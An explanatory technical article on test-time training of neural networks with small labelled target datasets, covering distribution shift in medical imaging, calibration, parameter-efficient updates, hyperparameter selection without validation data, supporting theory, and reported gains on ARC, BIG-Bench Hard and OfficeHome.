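# Test-time training on small labelled target datasets: accuracy, calibration and the cost of updating all weights

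## What is test-time training on a small labelled target set?

Test-time training means updating a neural network's weights after deployment, using data from the place or task where the network now has to work. The update uses gradient descent, the usual training method, which measures the network's error on some examples and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. In the labelled form, the examples come with correct answers, and there may be anywhere from a handful to a few hundred of them.

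A network trained to classify white blood cells in one centre's microscope images tends to do worse on another centre's, because lighting, cameras and backgrounds differ. In *Improving the generalizability of white blood cell classification with few-shot domain adaptation*, Chossegros, Delhommeau and colleagues (2024) trained a network on images from Barcelona and Munich to distinguish six cell types. They then used eight other image collections, each representing a clinical centre that has labelled a few of its own cells. For each of seven collections, they retrained the network on 20 to 100 labelled images from that collection and tested it on the rest. They did not retrain it for the eighth, which it already classified well. The network before this retraining is the source model, and the 20 to 100 local images are the target sample.

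The model can also predict a number instead of a category. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025) summarises a study across 23 hospitals of a network that reads intensive-care chest radiographs and estimates the distance from the tip of a breathing tube to the fork of the windpipe. Each hospital supplied only about 50 training images, and retraining the network on a hospital's own images cut the average error from 16.39 to 12.49 millimetres.

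### How new data can differ from old

Distribution shift is a difference between the data in a model's training set and the data it meets in use. Write $x$ for an input, such as an image, and $y$ for its label. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways,

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y),$$

and the usual names for shifts go by which factor moves.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but $p(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, a different scanner may produce darker images, but the correct diagnosis for any given image stays the same. Under label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change while each class looks the same, as when a cancer centre sees more tumours than a screening clinic. Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. Two hospitals that follow different diagnostic criteria will give the same image different labels, so the function a source model learned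 at the first hospital is wrong for the second. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, call this the most severe kind of shift. They also list a fourth kind, conditional shift, in which the appearance of a class, $p(x \mid y)$, changes. Their survey places scanner differences under both covariate and conditional shift, so the categories can overlap in practice.

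Different kinds of shift usually occur together. According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), *CheXpert* and *MIMIC-CXR*, two large public sets of chest X-rays, differ in scanner, disease prevalence and patient population. To separate the kinds of shift, Koyun (2026) ran two sets of transfers in *PRISM*, a benchmark of models for microscope images of tissue. In the first, five hospitals had annotated lymph-node images for tumour under a single definition, so only scanner, staining and patients varied. In the second, a classifier moved between datasets whose tissue, site and definition of a positive case all differed.

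The right remedy depends on the kind of shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that correcting for changed class frequencies can badly damage a model's probabilities if the look of the images changed instead. The main argument for collecting labels is that some shifts can't be detected without them. Unlabelled images can reveal that $p(x)$ has changed, but only labelled examples can show that the local doctors draw the line between two diagnoses differently, since the images themselves look the same.

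Luo, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Test Time Adaptation with Few-shot Guidance*, build their target sample from the same number of examples of each class. This is a sensible way to cover rare classes, but the balanced sample contains no information about how common each class is at the site.

### Scores, probabilities and calibration

A classifier gives each class a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of $C$ classes into probabilities that sum to one:

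$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the logits for neutrophil, monocyte and lymphocyte are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, averaged over the examples. The loss is 0.41 if the cell is a neutrophil and 2.41 if it is a lymphocyte. A language model works the same way. Every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is a class, and each token of the answer has its own loss.

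Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of the top class from 0.67 to 0.87 but doesn't change the ranking, so the answer stays the same. Accuracy depends only on the ranking. Whether 67% or 87% is the better number to report depends on calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match how often the predictions are right. When a calibrated model makes predictions with 90% confidence, nine in ten of them are correct.

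The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ test predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, which usually means the probability of the top class, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 75 are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. If these are its only predictions, the ECE is also 0.15. If it makes another 100 predictions at 60% confidence and 60 are correct, the ECE halves to 0.075. Because ECE uses the absolute value of the gap, it is the same whether a model is overconfident or underconfident by a given amount. A model with 75 correct answers out of 100 at 60% confidence is underconfident, but its ECE would also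 be 0.15.

A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. A classifier that gives every image the same answer, with a confidence equal to that answer's frequency, has an ECE of zero. Koyun found a similar case in a breast-tissue classifier based on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, with 33 labelled training images. The classifier put 92% of the test images into one of seven classes, yet ranked first of eight on calibration. ECE therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy. Comparing ECE across papers also takes care, because the method of calculating it varies. Koyun uses 15 bins of equal width and, for two-class tasks, bins by the probability of the positive class. An ECE calculated from a few dozen predictions is also an unreliable estimate.

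That ranking was computed after temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one number $T$, fitted on labelled data not used in training. A temperature of 2 would take the logits 4, 2 and 0 back to 2, 1 and 0. The top answer stays the same because the scaling never changes the order of the classes.

### Practices with the same name or the same purpose

The name "test-time training" comes from a method that uses no labels from the new data. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trained an image network on two tasks at once: recognising the object, and telling whether the picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The two tasks share the network's early layers. A new image has no label, but it can be rotated by a known angle. Ten gradient steps on the rotation task adjust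 the shared layers to that image, and the network then makes its prediction. The method is self-supervised, meaning that the training signal comes from the input itself. It helps only to the extent that getting better at detecting rotations also makes the network better at recognising objects, and it requires control over the original training, which must include the rotation task. With labelled examples neither condition applies, because the update trains the network on the actual task and can start from any pretrained model.

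Entropy minimisation doesn't need a second task. Entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, measures how spread out a prediction is, and it is lowest when one class has all the probability. The best-known method, Tent, lowers the entropy of predictions on incoming unlabelled data by adjusting only the network's normalisation layers. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that this relies on confident predictions usually being correct. The assumption matters because entropy doesn't depend on the true label. In the blood-cell example, doubling the logits lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 without changing the answer, whether or not the cell is a neutrophil. By contrast, the NLL on a labelled example would rise sharply if the answer were wrong.

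In-context learning, by contrast, does use labelled examples. A user puts them into a language model's input, followed by the new question, and the model continues the pattern. The weights don't change, so the examples have no effect once they leave the input. In-context learning is therefore the obvious baseline for an update, and *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) first examines when an update gives a lower error than in-context learning. The two methods can also be combined. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues did this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver must infer a rule from two to seven pairs of coloured grids. They updated a language model's weights on the pairs and then put the same pairs into its input.

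The term "test-time training" is also used for some sequence architectures, but with a different meaning. A recurrent network reads a text piece by piece and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. In designs such as TTT-Layer, the hidden state is itself a small set of weights that the network updates with every new token. These updates are part of how the architecture normally reads, use no human labels, and last only for the current sequence. Akyürek and colleagues describe this usage in a footnote as related but distinct.

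Ordinary fine-tuning is the hardest method to distinguish from test-time training, because both start from a pretrained model and minimise the loss on labelled examples. But fine-tuning usually happens before release and on a much larger dataset, while test-time training happens where the model is deployed, on whatever labels are available there. Authors use different names for the same operation. Chossegros and colleagues call theirs few-shot domain adaptation. Luo and colleagues call theirs few-shot test-time adaptation, and after fine-tuning on the target sample they keep updating the model on unlabelled data, using its more reliable predictions as labels. Niu and colleagues define it more narrowly, counting an update only if the running system benefits from it within the same deployment. This excludes data saved for a separate round of retraining. Under this definition, a hospital that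 retrains its model the week before switching it on is a borderline case, although the computation is the same.

### How long the update lasts

Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so what the model learns from one is of little use for the next. Akyürek and colleagues therefore train a separate small set of added weights for each puzzle by default. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) describes an image network that is also trained separately for each puzzle, starting from the same trained weights each time and using that puzzle's few example pairs. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) describes this resetting most explicitly. Its model returns to its original weights after every query that prompted an update, though its training examples are synthetic.

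A blood laboratory has no reason to do this, because its microscope and staining change little from day to day, so one update per site can serve every later image. The 23-hospital study of breathing tubes also tested continual learning, in which the model was updated at one hospital after another and kept the updates from each one.

A bad update spoils only one answer if the weights are reset after each task, but it affects every later prediction if they are kept. Keeping the weights also carries forward any forgetting, which is the loss of abilities that the source model had. The standard version of Sun and colleagues' method discards the changed weights after each image, while the online version carries them over to the next, assuming that the images come from the same or a slowly changing source.

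### Which weights change

A full update may change every weight in the network. A parameter-efficient update changes or adds only a small set and freezes the rest. The most common choice for large language models is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

For a $W_0$ of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ trainable parameters, 1/128 of the 16,777,216 in $W_0$. $B$ normally starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the source model. Training fewer parameters limits flexibility, because the change to the layer's output always stays within a subspace of at most 16 dimensions, out of 4,096.

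Other methods train only some of the parts that the network already has. Biases are the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. Normalisation layers give the signals inside the network a standard mean and spread, then apply a learned scale and shift, which an update can train. The last layer turns the network's internal description of an input into logits. A trainable prompt, like LoRA, adds new parameters. These are a few vectors placed in front of the real input, which gradient descent adjusts as if they were weights. For a network 4,096 numbers wide, the sizes compare as follows.

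| What the update trains | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|
| All weights | 16,777,216 in each square matrix |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 for each square matrix |
| Biases | 4,096 per layer |
| Normalisation scale and shift | 8,192 per normalisation layer |
| Last layer, six classes | 24,582 in all |
| Prompt of 20 vectors | 81,920 in all |

Niu and colleagues advise using the smallest of these that can capture the expected shift, and they see no general accuracy advantage in a larger one. Their survey deals mostly with updates made without labels, where changing many weights based on an unreliable signal can ruin a model. Correct labels reduce this risk but don't remove it, because a network with millions of free weights can fit 50 examples in many ways, and only some of those work on new examples.

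## How does the update work, and why can a few labels be enough?

Akyürek and colleagues set out the general procedure of test-time training for language models, and it needs little change for an image classifier:

1. Copy the source model's weights, $\theta_0$.
2. Build a training set from the target sample. It can be the labelled examples themselves or a larger set made out of them.
3. Choose a loss, usually the NLL of the correct answers, and decide which parameters may change.
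4. Calculate the gradient of the loss on some or all of the training set, and take a small step against it: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$. The number $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate.
5. Repeat step 4 a few times and stop before the model starts to memorise the examples.
6. Predict the new inputs with the updated weights.
7. Go back to $\theta_0$, or keep the new weights for later inputs.

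The training can be very short. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 text tasks that test reasoning. For each task, Akyürek and colleagues used ten labelled examples and took 40 gradient steps, with five training sequences per step and a learning rate of 0.0001. For each ARC puzzle, they made up to 250 sequences from its few example pairs and went through them twice, two at a time, for at most 250 steps.

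### One step by hand

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a blood cell is a neutrophil (label 1) or not (label 0). The earlier layers have turned the image into two features, $x = (1, 2)$, and the last layer has the weights $w = (0.5, -0.5)$. The logit for label 1 is

$$z = 0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5.$$

With the other logit fixed at zero, softmax gives label 1 a probability of $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z}) = 0.378$. The cell is in fact a neutrophil, so the model is wrong, and the NLL is 0.974. The gradient of the NLL with respect to the weights is the error in the probability times the features:

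$$(p - 1)\,x = -0.622 \times (1, 2) = (-0.622, -1.245).$$

A step of size 0.1 against this gradient gives the weights $(0.562, -0.376)$. The logit rises to $-0.189$, the probability to 0.453, and the loss falls to 0.792. The model still gets the cell wrong, but a second step would raise the probability to 0.521 and correct the answer. In a full update, the same error signal travels back through the earlier layers, so the features would change too.

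The step also changes predictions for cells outside the target sample. It raises the logit of a cell with features $(1, 1)$ from 0 to 0.187, so the cell's probability of being a neutrophil goes from 0.5 to 0.547. The change in the logit is the step size times the error times the dot product of this cell's features with those of the labelled cell, $0.1 \times 0.622 \times 3$. For a cell with features $(2, -1)$, the dot product is zero, so the prediction stays the same.

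A few labels can be enough in large part because the source model may already give similar features to cells of the same type. If it does, a correction learned from one cell carries over to the others, and so does an error learned from a wrong label. A network with random weights has no such features and would have to learn them from the same few labels.

### Making more training data from the same labels

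The same labelled pairs can be arranged into several training tasks for a language model that receives examples in its input. Akyürek and colleagues use a leave-one-out construction, in which each labelled example in turn becomes the question and the remaining examples are placed before it as context. A puzzle with pairs A, B and C yields three tasks: predict C from A and B, B from A and C, and A from B and C. Using both orders of the context examples doubles that to six. Ten pairs give ten tasks, each with 362,880 possible context orders, so training uses only a random selection.

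The format matches the prompt at prediction time, which contains all the labelled pairs followed by a new input. Training on each pair alone takes less compute, but it was less accurate on both ARC and BIG-Bench Hard.

Accuracy also depends on which answers enter the loss. Akyürek and colleagues train the model to predict the final answer and each earlier answer in the context, given the pairs before it. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy was about three points lower when only the final answer counted toward the loss, and about two points lower when the model also had to predict the questions.

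Transforming the examples enlarges the training set further. For a classifier, the transformation must preserve the label, so rotation is safe for an image of a neutrophil but not for a handwritten 6, which becomes a 9 when turned upside down. In ARC the answer is a grid, so Akyürek and colleagues rotate, flip or recolour the input and output grids of every pair in the same way. The rule may change from "move left" to "move up", but it stays consistent within the puzzle. Rotations and flips can also be undone, so at prediction time the model solves several transformed versions of the puzzle, the transformations are reversed on its answers, and the final answer is chosen by vote. The text tasks in BIG-Bench Hard have no comparable transformations, so their training sets can be enlarged only with leave-one-out tasks and reordering.

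Another option is to pool the examples of several tasks into one update. This improved performance on BIG-Bench Hard, where many tasks are related and the written instructions distinguish them. It hurt performance on ARC, where all puzzles have the same format but different rules.

Rearranging the examples makes it harder for the model to get the answers right by memorising an order or an orientation, but it adds no labels. If a puzzle has three pairs, all 250 training sequences derive from three answers. Every leave-one-out task uses every pair, so one wrong answer contaminates all the tasks.

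### Keeping the weights near the source model

A model overfits when it improves on its training examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) describes the usual pattern, in which the training loss keeps falling while the loss on new data levels off and then starts to rise. Early stopping means ending training around the point where that rise begins.

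The learning rate and the number of steps together limit how far the weights can move. In the worked example, a single step with a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.1 would raise the probability from 0.378 to 0.932 and shift the logit of every similar cell ten times as far, which is a large change to base on one image.

Stopping early therefore amounts to a preference for solutions close to the source model, as *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) points out. That paper makes the preference explicit by adding a penalty to the loss, under the name L2-SP (the SP is for "starting point"):

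$$L(w) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2.$$

The standard penalty, weight decay, pulls the weights towards zero and so away from what the source model learned, whereas L2-SP pulls them towards the source weights $w_0$.

The penalty strength $\alpha$ is hard to set. Without a penalty, continued training on the worked example would push the probability ever closer to 1. With $\alpha = 1$ it settles at 0.716, but with $\alpha = 10$ it settles at 0.445, so the model never learns the correct answer. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) reports the same problem in real networks, where a strong penalty leads to a poor fit and a weak one doesn't regularise enough. Its method applies the penalty only when a condition checked during training is met.

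Whether the penalty helps also depends on how much the new data differ from the old. In *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021), L2-SP beat weight decay on Caltech, a set of everyday object photographs, but did worse on datasets chosen for their difference from ImageNet, the source model's training data. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) found plain weight decay very competitive on birds, cars, aircraft and flowers. It also found that on a dataset of dogs, which is close to ImageNet, the weights moved well away from their starting values even with L2-SP, so staying close to those values may not be why the penalty works. Keeping the weights near their source values makes more sense for a new microscope looking at the same cell types than for a hospital with different diagnostic criteria.

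A full update may stay close to the pretrained weights even without a penalty for moving away from them. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far each block of a 12-block image network moved when they trained it on at most ten images per class. A full update moved a block by 0.01 to 0.07, and LoRA moved it by 0.4 to 1.0. They had expected the full update to overfit, and they attribute the lack of overfitting to these small movements. But LoRA was slightly more accurate on the same benchmark despite moving further, so distance alone doesn't predict how well an update generalises.

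There is some theory for early stopping as well. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, study very wide transformers that start from pretrained weights and predict a number. In such a network the update adds a weighted sum of similarities to the source model's prediction:

$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \sum_i \zeta_i\, K(x, x_i).$$

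Here $x_i$ are the training inputs, and $K$ is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at two inputs. If only the last layer is updated, $K$ is the dot product of features from the worked example. If training stops at the best moment, the mean squared error is at most of order $N^{-1/2}$ for $N$ examples. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, so halving the bound on the typical error takes sixteen times as many examples. The best moment depends on the noise in the labels and on the distance between the source function and the true one. Both are unknown in practice, and Sun and Raskutti call the exact optimum intractable.

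### Choosing settings without a validation set

The learning rate, the number of steps and the penalty strength are hyperparameters, which are settings that training doesn't learn. The usual way to choose them is to hold back some labelled data as a validation set and keep the settings that do best on it. A small target sample leaves little to hold back. If a model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on ten held-out examples has a standard error of 13 percentage points, which is far too large for comparing two stopping points. A bigger validation set would give a better estimate but leave less data to train on.

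Fixed default settings are risky too. Luo, Zhang and colleagues drew ten training sets, each with one labelled image per class, from the same collection of satellite images and searched for the best settings for each set. The best number of passes through the data ranged from 15 to 40. The best learning rate for the pretrained layers ranged from 0.000002 to 0.00005, a factor of 25. On a single training set, accuracy varied from around 20% to over 60% depending on the settings.

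Cross-validation avoids the need for a separate validation set by splitting the sample into parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the others. Luo, Zhang and colleagues found it unreliable with few examples. One image per class can't be split, and with a few more images per class, cross-validation selects settings suited to a smaller training set than the final one.

*Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) reports a more favourable result. With cross-validation on as few as four target examples, performance mostly stayed within 10% of what a large validation set achieved, though a gap of that size can still cancel a modest gain. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) re-examined a method called ADAPET on sets of 32 examples. ADAPET's published advantage over earlier methods disappeared once the stopping point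 and one other setting had to be chosen without extra validation examples. On one reading task, the selected settings were about as bad as the worst available. It is therefore worth checking how the settings were chosen when a paper reports gains from a small target sample.

One workaround is to tune the settings on other tasks and then keep them fixed. Akyürek and colleagues chose their learning rate and number of passes for ARC on 80 puzzles, and they acknowledge that this may have biased their comparisons on those puzzles. A hospital group could likewise tune on the sites where it has already adapted a model. The settings may not transfer, because Luo, Zhang and colleagues found that even the settings that were best on average differed between datasets.

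Outside data can also stand in for a validation set. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) uses related images retrieved from other sources. Choosing the saved version of the model that performs best on these images alone gives the first version, because further training makes the model worse on them, while choosing by accuracy on the training examples alone gives the last. The method picks a compromise between the two.

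Luo, Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a single setting by running the update with a grid of settings and averaging the resulting logits. On the satellite images, nine combinations of learning rates gave accuracies between 42.5% and 71.0%, with a mean of 60.0%, and averaging their logits gave 70.2%. This requires nine updates instead of one, and the grid still has to be centred on sensible values, which they chose with the help of a separate labelled dataset.

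### The right loss, measured with noise

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss over all the data at the new site, and $\hat g$ the average gradient over $n$ labelled examples. If the examples are independent random draws from the site's data, $\hat g$ equals $g$ on average, and its typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the gradients of single examples. Four times as many labels therefore halve the error. With plentiful unlabelled data, entropy minimisation also has a precise gradient, but it is the gradient of a different loss from the one we want to reduce.

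Suppose that 80% of the cells with features $(1, 2)$ are neutrophils. The error term $p - y$ from the worked example is then $-0.622$ for the neutrophils and $+0.378$ for the other cells, with an average of $-0.422$. A single labelled cell has a 20% chance of pushing the weights the wrong way. An average over 16 cells typically differs from $-0.422$ by about 0.1, so the direction is almost certainly right.

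The gradient on the labelled examples is an unbiased estimate of the gradient on new data only if the examples are drawn at random, which a class-balanced sample isn't, and only for the first step. After that, the weights already depend on these particular examples, so the estimate becomes biased and overfitting begins.

How many labels are enough? A standard calculation gives a rough answer for one step. If the curvature of the loss is at most $M$, a step of size $\eta$ lowers the expected loss by at least

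$$\eta \lVert g\rVert^2 - \frac{M\eta^2}{2}\left(\lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right),$$

and with the best step size this becomes

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2M}\cdot\frac{n}{n + n_0}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

With $n_0$ labels, the guaranteed gain is half of what unlimited labels would guarantee. The formula depends on how much the examples agree and doesn't include the number of weights. If a source model makes the same mistake on most images from a new scanner, $g$ is large compared with the noise and a few labels are enough. If the model is already nearly right, $g$ is small, and it takes many labels to find out what to change.

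### A model simple enough to solve

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, work out the effect of a single gradient step in a very simple transformer, with one layer of linear attention. Each task is a list of $d$ numbers, $\beta$, and the label of an input $x$ is the dot product $\beta \cdot x$. The model receives $n$ labelled pairs in its input and predicts the label of a new one. Pretraining has given it the weights that work best on average across random tasks. It then meets one particular task and takes one step on $k$ further labelled pairs. The squared error falls by approximately

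$$\frac{k}{k+d}\left(\frac{d}{n+d}\right)^3 \lVert\beta\rVert^2.$$

The first factor has the same form as before, with $d$ in place of $n_0$. With $d = 400$ and $n = 200$, the pretrained model's error is 0.667 in units of $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$, and one step with unlimited labels would cut it by 0.296. With 400 labels the cut would be half as large, and with 40 it would be 9% as large, lowering the error only to 0.640. A few labels achieve little here because all 400 numbers are unknown and equally important.

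In this example, with more than about 360 labels, one step from weights of zero gives a lower error than one step from the pretrained weights. Gozeten and colleagues explain that a single step can change the weight matrix only in a very restricted way, which isn't enough to undo the effect of pretraining. They saw a similar crossover in a network with the GPT-2 architecture, again on synthetic linear data.

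The formula assumes normally distributed inputs, exactly linear labels without noise, and the best possible step size. That step size depends on the length of $\beta$, which is part of what the model has to learn, so the formula treats the problem of choosing settings as already solved. The analysis also keeps the same $n$ pairs as context, whereas leave-one-out training rotates them. It excludes standard softmax attention and multi-layer networks. It covers only squared error, so it doesn't show how a step changes a classifier's probabilities.

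Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, remove some of these restrictions. Their labels follow an unknown curve, $y = f(\beta \cdot x)$ plus noise, and the curve changes from task to task. More importantly, $\beta$ always lies in a space of only $r$ dimensions, which pretraining can discover. Apart from a term that shrinks as the network gets wider, the error after the update is at most of order

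$$\sqrt{\frac{r^{3/2}}{N}}$$

for $N$ labelled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, once $N$ passes a minimum that also depends on $r$. The full input dimension $d$ has dropped out. An input may have thousands of dimensions, but if tasks differ in only ten of them and the source model has learned which ten, the labels only have to settle those. The result is still for a one-layer transformer on artificial data. The final predictor also ignores the labelled examples in the input, unlike that of Akyürek and colleagues.

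### Specialising a model that can't do everything at once

An update can also help when there is no distribution shift. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, argue that even large models lack the capacity to represent everything in their training data well at once. An update improves the model's fit to the task at hand by giving up some accuracy elsewhere.

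Their theory describes each input by the few concepts that are active in it, $s$ out of a total of $d_1$, and takes the correct output to be a weighted sum of those concepts. The network has only $d_2$ features, far fewer than there are concepts, so the concepts overlap, and a single last layer can't give each of them its proper weight everywhere. In an example that Hübotter and colleagues construct, the best such layer has a squared error of $1 - d_2/d_1$. With 512 features and 4,096 concepts this is 0.875, when always answering zero would score 1. Among similar inputs, however, only a few concepts matter. If the last layer is retrained on the $k$ most similar labelled examples, the squared error is at most of order

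$$\frac{\sigma^2\, s \log(d_1/s)}{k},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the noise in the labels. With 16 active concepts out of 4,096, $s\log(d_1/s)$ is about 89, so the number of labels needed depends mostly on how many concepts are active and very little on how many exist.

To test this, they found the 50 most similar training images for each ImageNet test image and retrained the last layer on those. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 79.4%. When they applied ten of these specialised layers to the entire test set, accuracy averaged 77.0%, lower than before the update. On handwritten digits, retraining raised accuracy from 98.6% to 99.0%, but the specialised layers averaged only 36.4% on the entire test set. This drop is weak evidence about capacity, because a layer trained on 50 similar-looking digits will do badly on other digits in any network. The effect of model size is better evidence, because the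 gain shrank as the models grew, as it should if the update makes up for missing capacity. This held both for images and for language models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The proof assumes that similar inputs have similar features and that the update finds a solution involving few concepts. Ordinary training doesn't enforce the second condition, although in the ImageNet experiment a layer restricted to about 40 concepts did as well as an unrestricted one. The theory covers only the last layer and doesn't address distribution shift. The update it describes uses examples from the original training data, selected anew for each test input, instead of one sample per site. The argument also applies to images from one hospital if they involve fewer concepts than the source model's whole training set. That is plausible for a laboratory that only looks at blood cells, but Hübotter and colleagues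 didn't test it.

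## How much accuracy does it gain, and with how many labels?

Updating language models at test time drew wide attention after Akyürek and colleagues reported results on ARC puzzles. They first fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on synthetic puzzles, then tested it on 80 ARC puzzles, 20 from each of four difficulty levels. The model had two attempts at each test grid, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every answer matched exactly. With the example pairs in its input and no update, the model solved 5% of the puzzles. When it was updated on each puzzle's own two to seven example pairs, it solved 29%.

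The paper uses units inconsistently. The text gives 5% and 29%, but in most of its other comparisons, 29 is the number of puzzles solved, which would be 36% of 80. An opening chart shows a gain of 27.5 points. The gain is between 24 and 30 points, depending on which figures are right.

Akyürek and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the method at a time. The full method solved 29 puzzles. It solved 13 without the rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of the examples, 18 when trained on each pair alone instead of on leave-one-out tasks, 22 with one set of added weights shared by all puzzles, and 26 with a loss on the final answer alone. More than half of the successes therefore depended on the transformed copies, and few practical tasks allow similar transformations.

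Test-time training, together with a vote over transformed versions of each puzzle, raised the accuracy of a model with eight billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1% on the full public set of 400 puzzles. The change in weights therefore accounts for only part of the 28.8-point gain. The same procedure raised another team's model, which already used a simpler form of test-time training, from 39.3% to 53.0%. That model reached 61.9% when combined with a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles, close to the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the distribution shift is larger there, and acknowledge that Llama may have seen the public puzzles during its original training.

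All of these updates used LoRA. Akyürek and colleagues trained every weight only in the preparatory stage, so their results can't show whether a full update at test time would have done better or worse.

These scores have since been surpassed. ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and 95.8% on their harder successor (ARC-AGI-2). Test-time training remained prominent in the foundation's yearly contest. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the top three entries that year made progress in test-time training and in combining several predictions, and the winner scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms the top score, Yi-Chia Chen's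 91.25%. Faisal credits the year's advances to both symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, so it is unclear how much weight updates contributed. The 2024 experiment is still useful because it compares the same model with and without an update.

### Ten examples of a text task

BIG-Bench Hard gives a cleaner comparison because it involved no preparatory fine-tuning or voting. Akyürek and colleagues drew ten labelled examples per task and tested Llama 3.1 8B on the rest, 240 for most tasks. They repeated this with five different draws. Average accuracy over the 27 tasks was 40.9% with no examples, 50.5% with the ten examples in the input, and 57.8% when the model also trained on them. The last two figures have a standard error of about 0.2 points.

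Giving the model ten labelled examples as input raised accuracy by 9.6 points, and training on the same ten added another 7.3. The gain from training depended heavily on how the training set was built. Training on each pair alone reached only 51.5% accuracy, and training on leave-one-out tasks in a single fixed order reached 55.7%. Akyürek and colleagues also searched over four learning rates and three step counts, which a user with only ten labelled examples can't easily do.

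The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Change in accuracy from the update | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Gain of 5 points or more | 9 |
| Gain of 2 to 5 points | 3 |
| Less than 2 points either way | 13 |
| Loss of 2 points or more | 2 |

The largest gains, some of them between 20 and 50 points, came on closing brackets in the right order, picking the funniest misspelling of a name, recommending similar films and putting adjectives in the right order. Only two tasks lost accuracy. Boolean Expressions, which asks whether a logical formula is true, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%, and Penguins in a Table fell by 2 to 5 points.

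Akyürek and colleagues suggest that updates help with structured patterns but not with step-by-step calculation, though they call the question open. Their results fit this idea only loosely. Film recommendation follows no formal rule, yet it had one of the four biggest gains. Accuracy also improved at all three difficulty levels of Tracking Shuffled Objects, which requires following a series of swaps. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which makes logical formulas harder with or without an update. The experiment therefore can't show how much an update would add to a model that reasons before it answers.

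### Images in an unfamiliar style

For image classifiers, the natural comparison is with updates that use no labels. Luo and colleagues tested their few-shot method on OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of object in four styles: artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. They trained a network on three styles and adapted it to the fourth, taking each style in turn. Before adaptation, the network averaged 67.4% accuracy. Tent, the entropy-minimisation method, raised this to 68.0%, and the best method without labels reached 68.7%.

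Ordinary fine-tuning on one labelled image per class, 65 images in all, beat Tent. With three images per class, the full method beat the best method that used no labels by 3.8 points. Accuracy rose quickly up to about ten images per class, and it reached 76.5% in the main experiments, which used between 5 and 16. Fine-tuning on the labelled images contributed 6.6 points of the gain, and the later stage, which keeps updating on unlabelled images, added 2.5.

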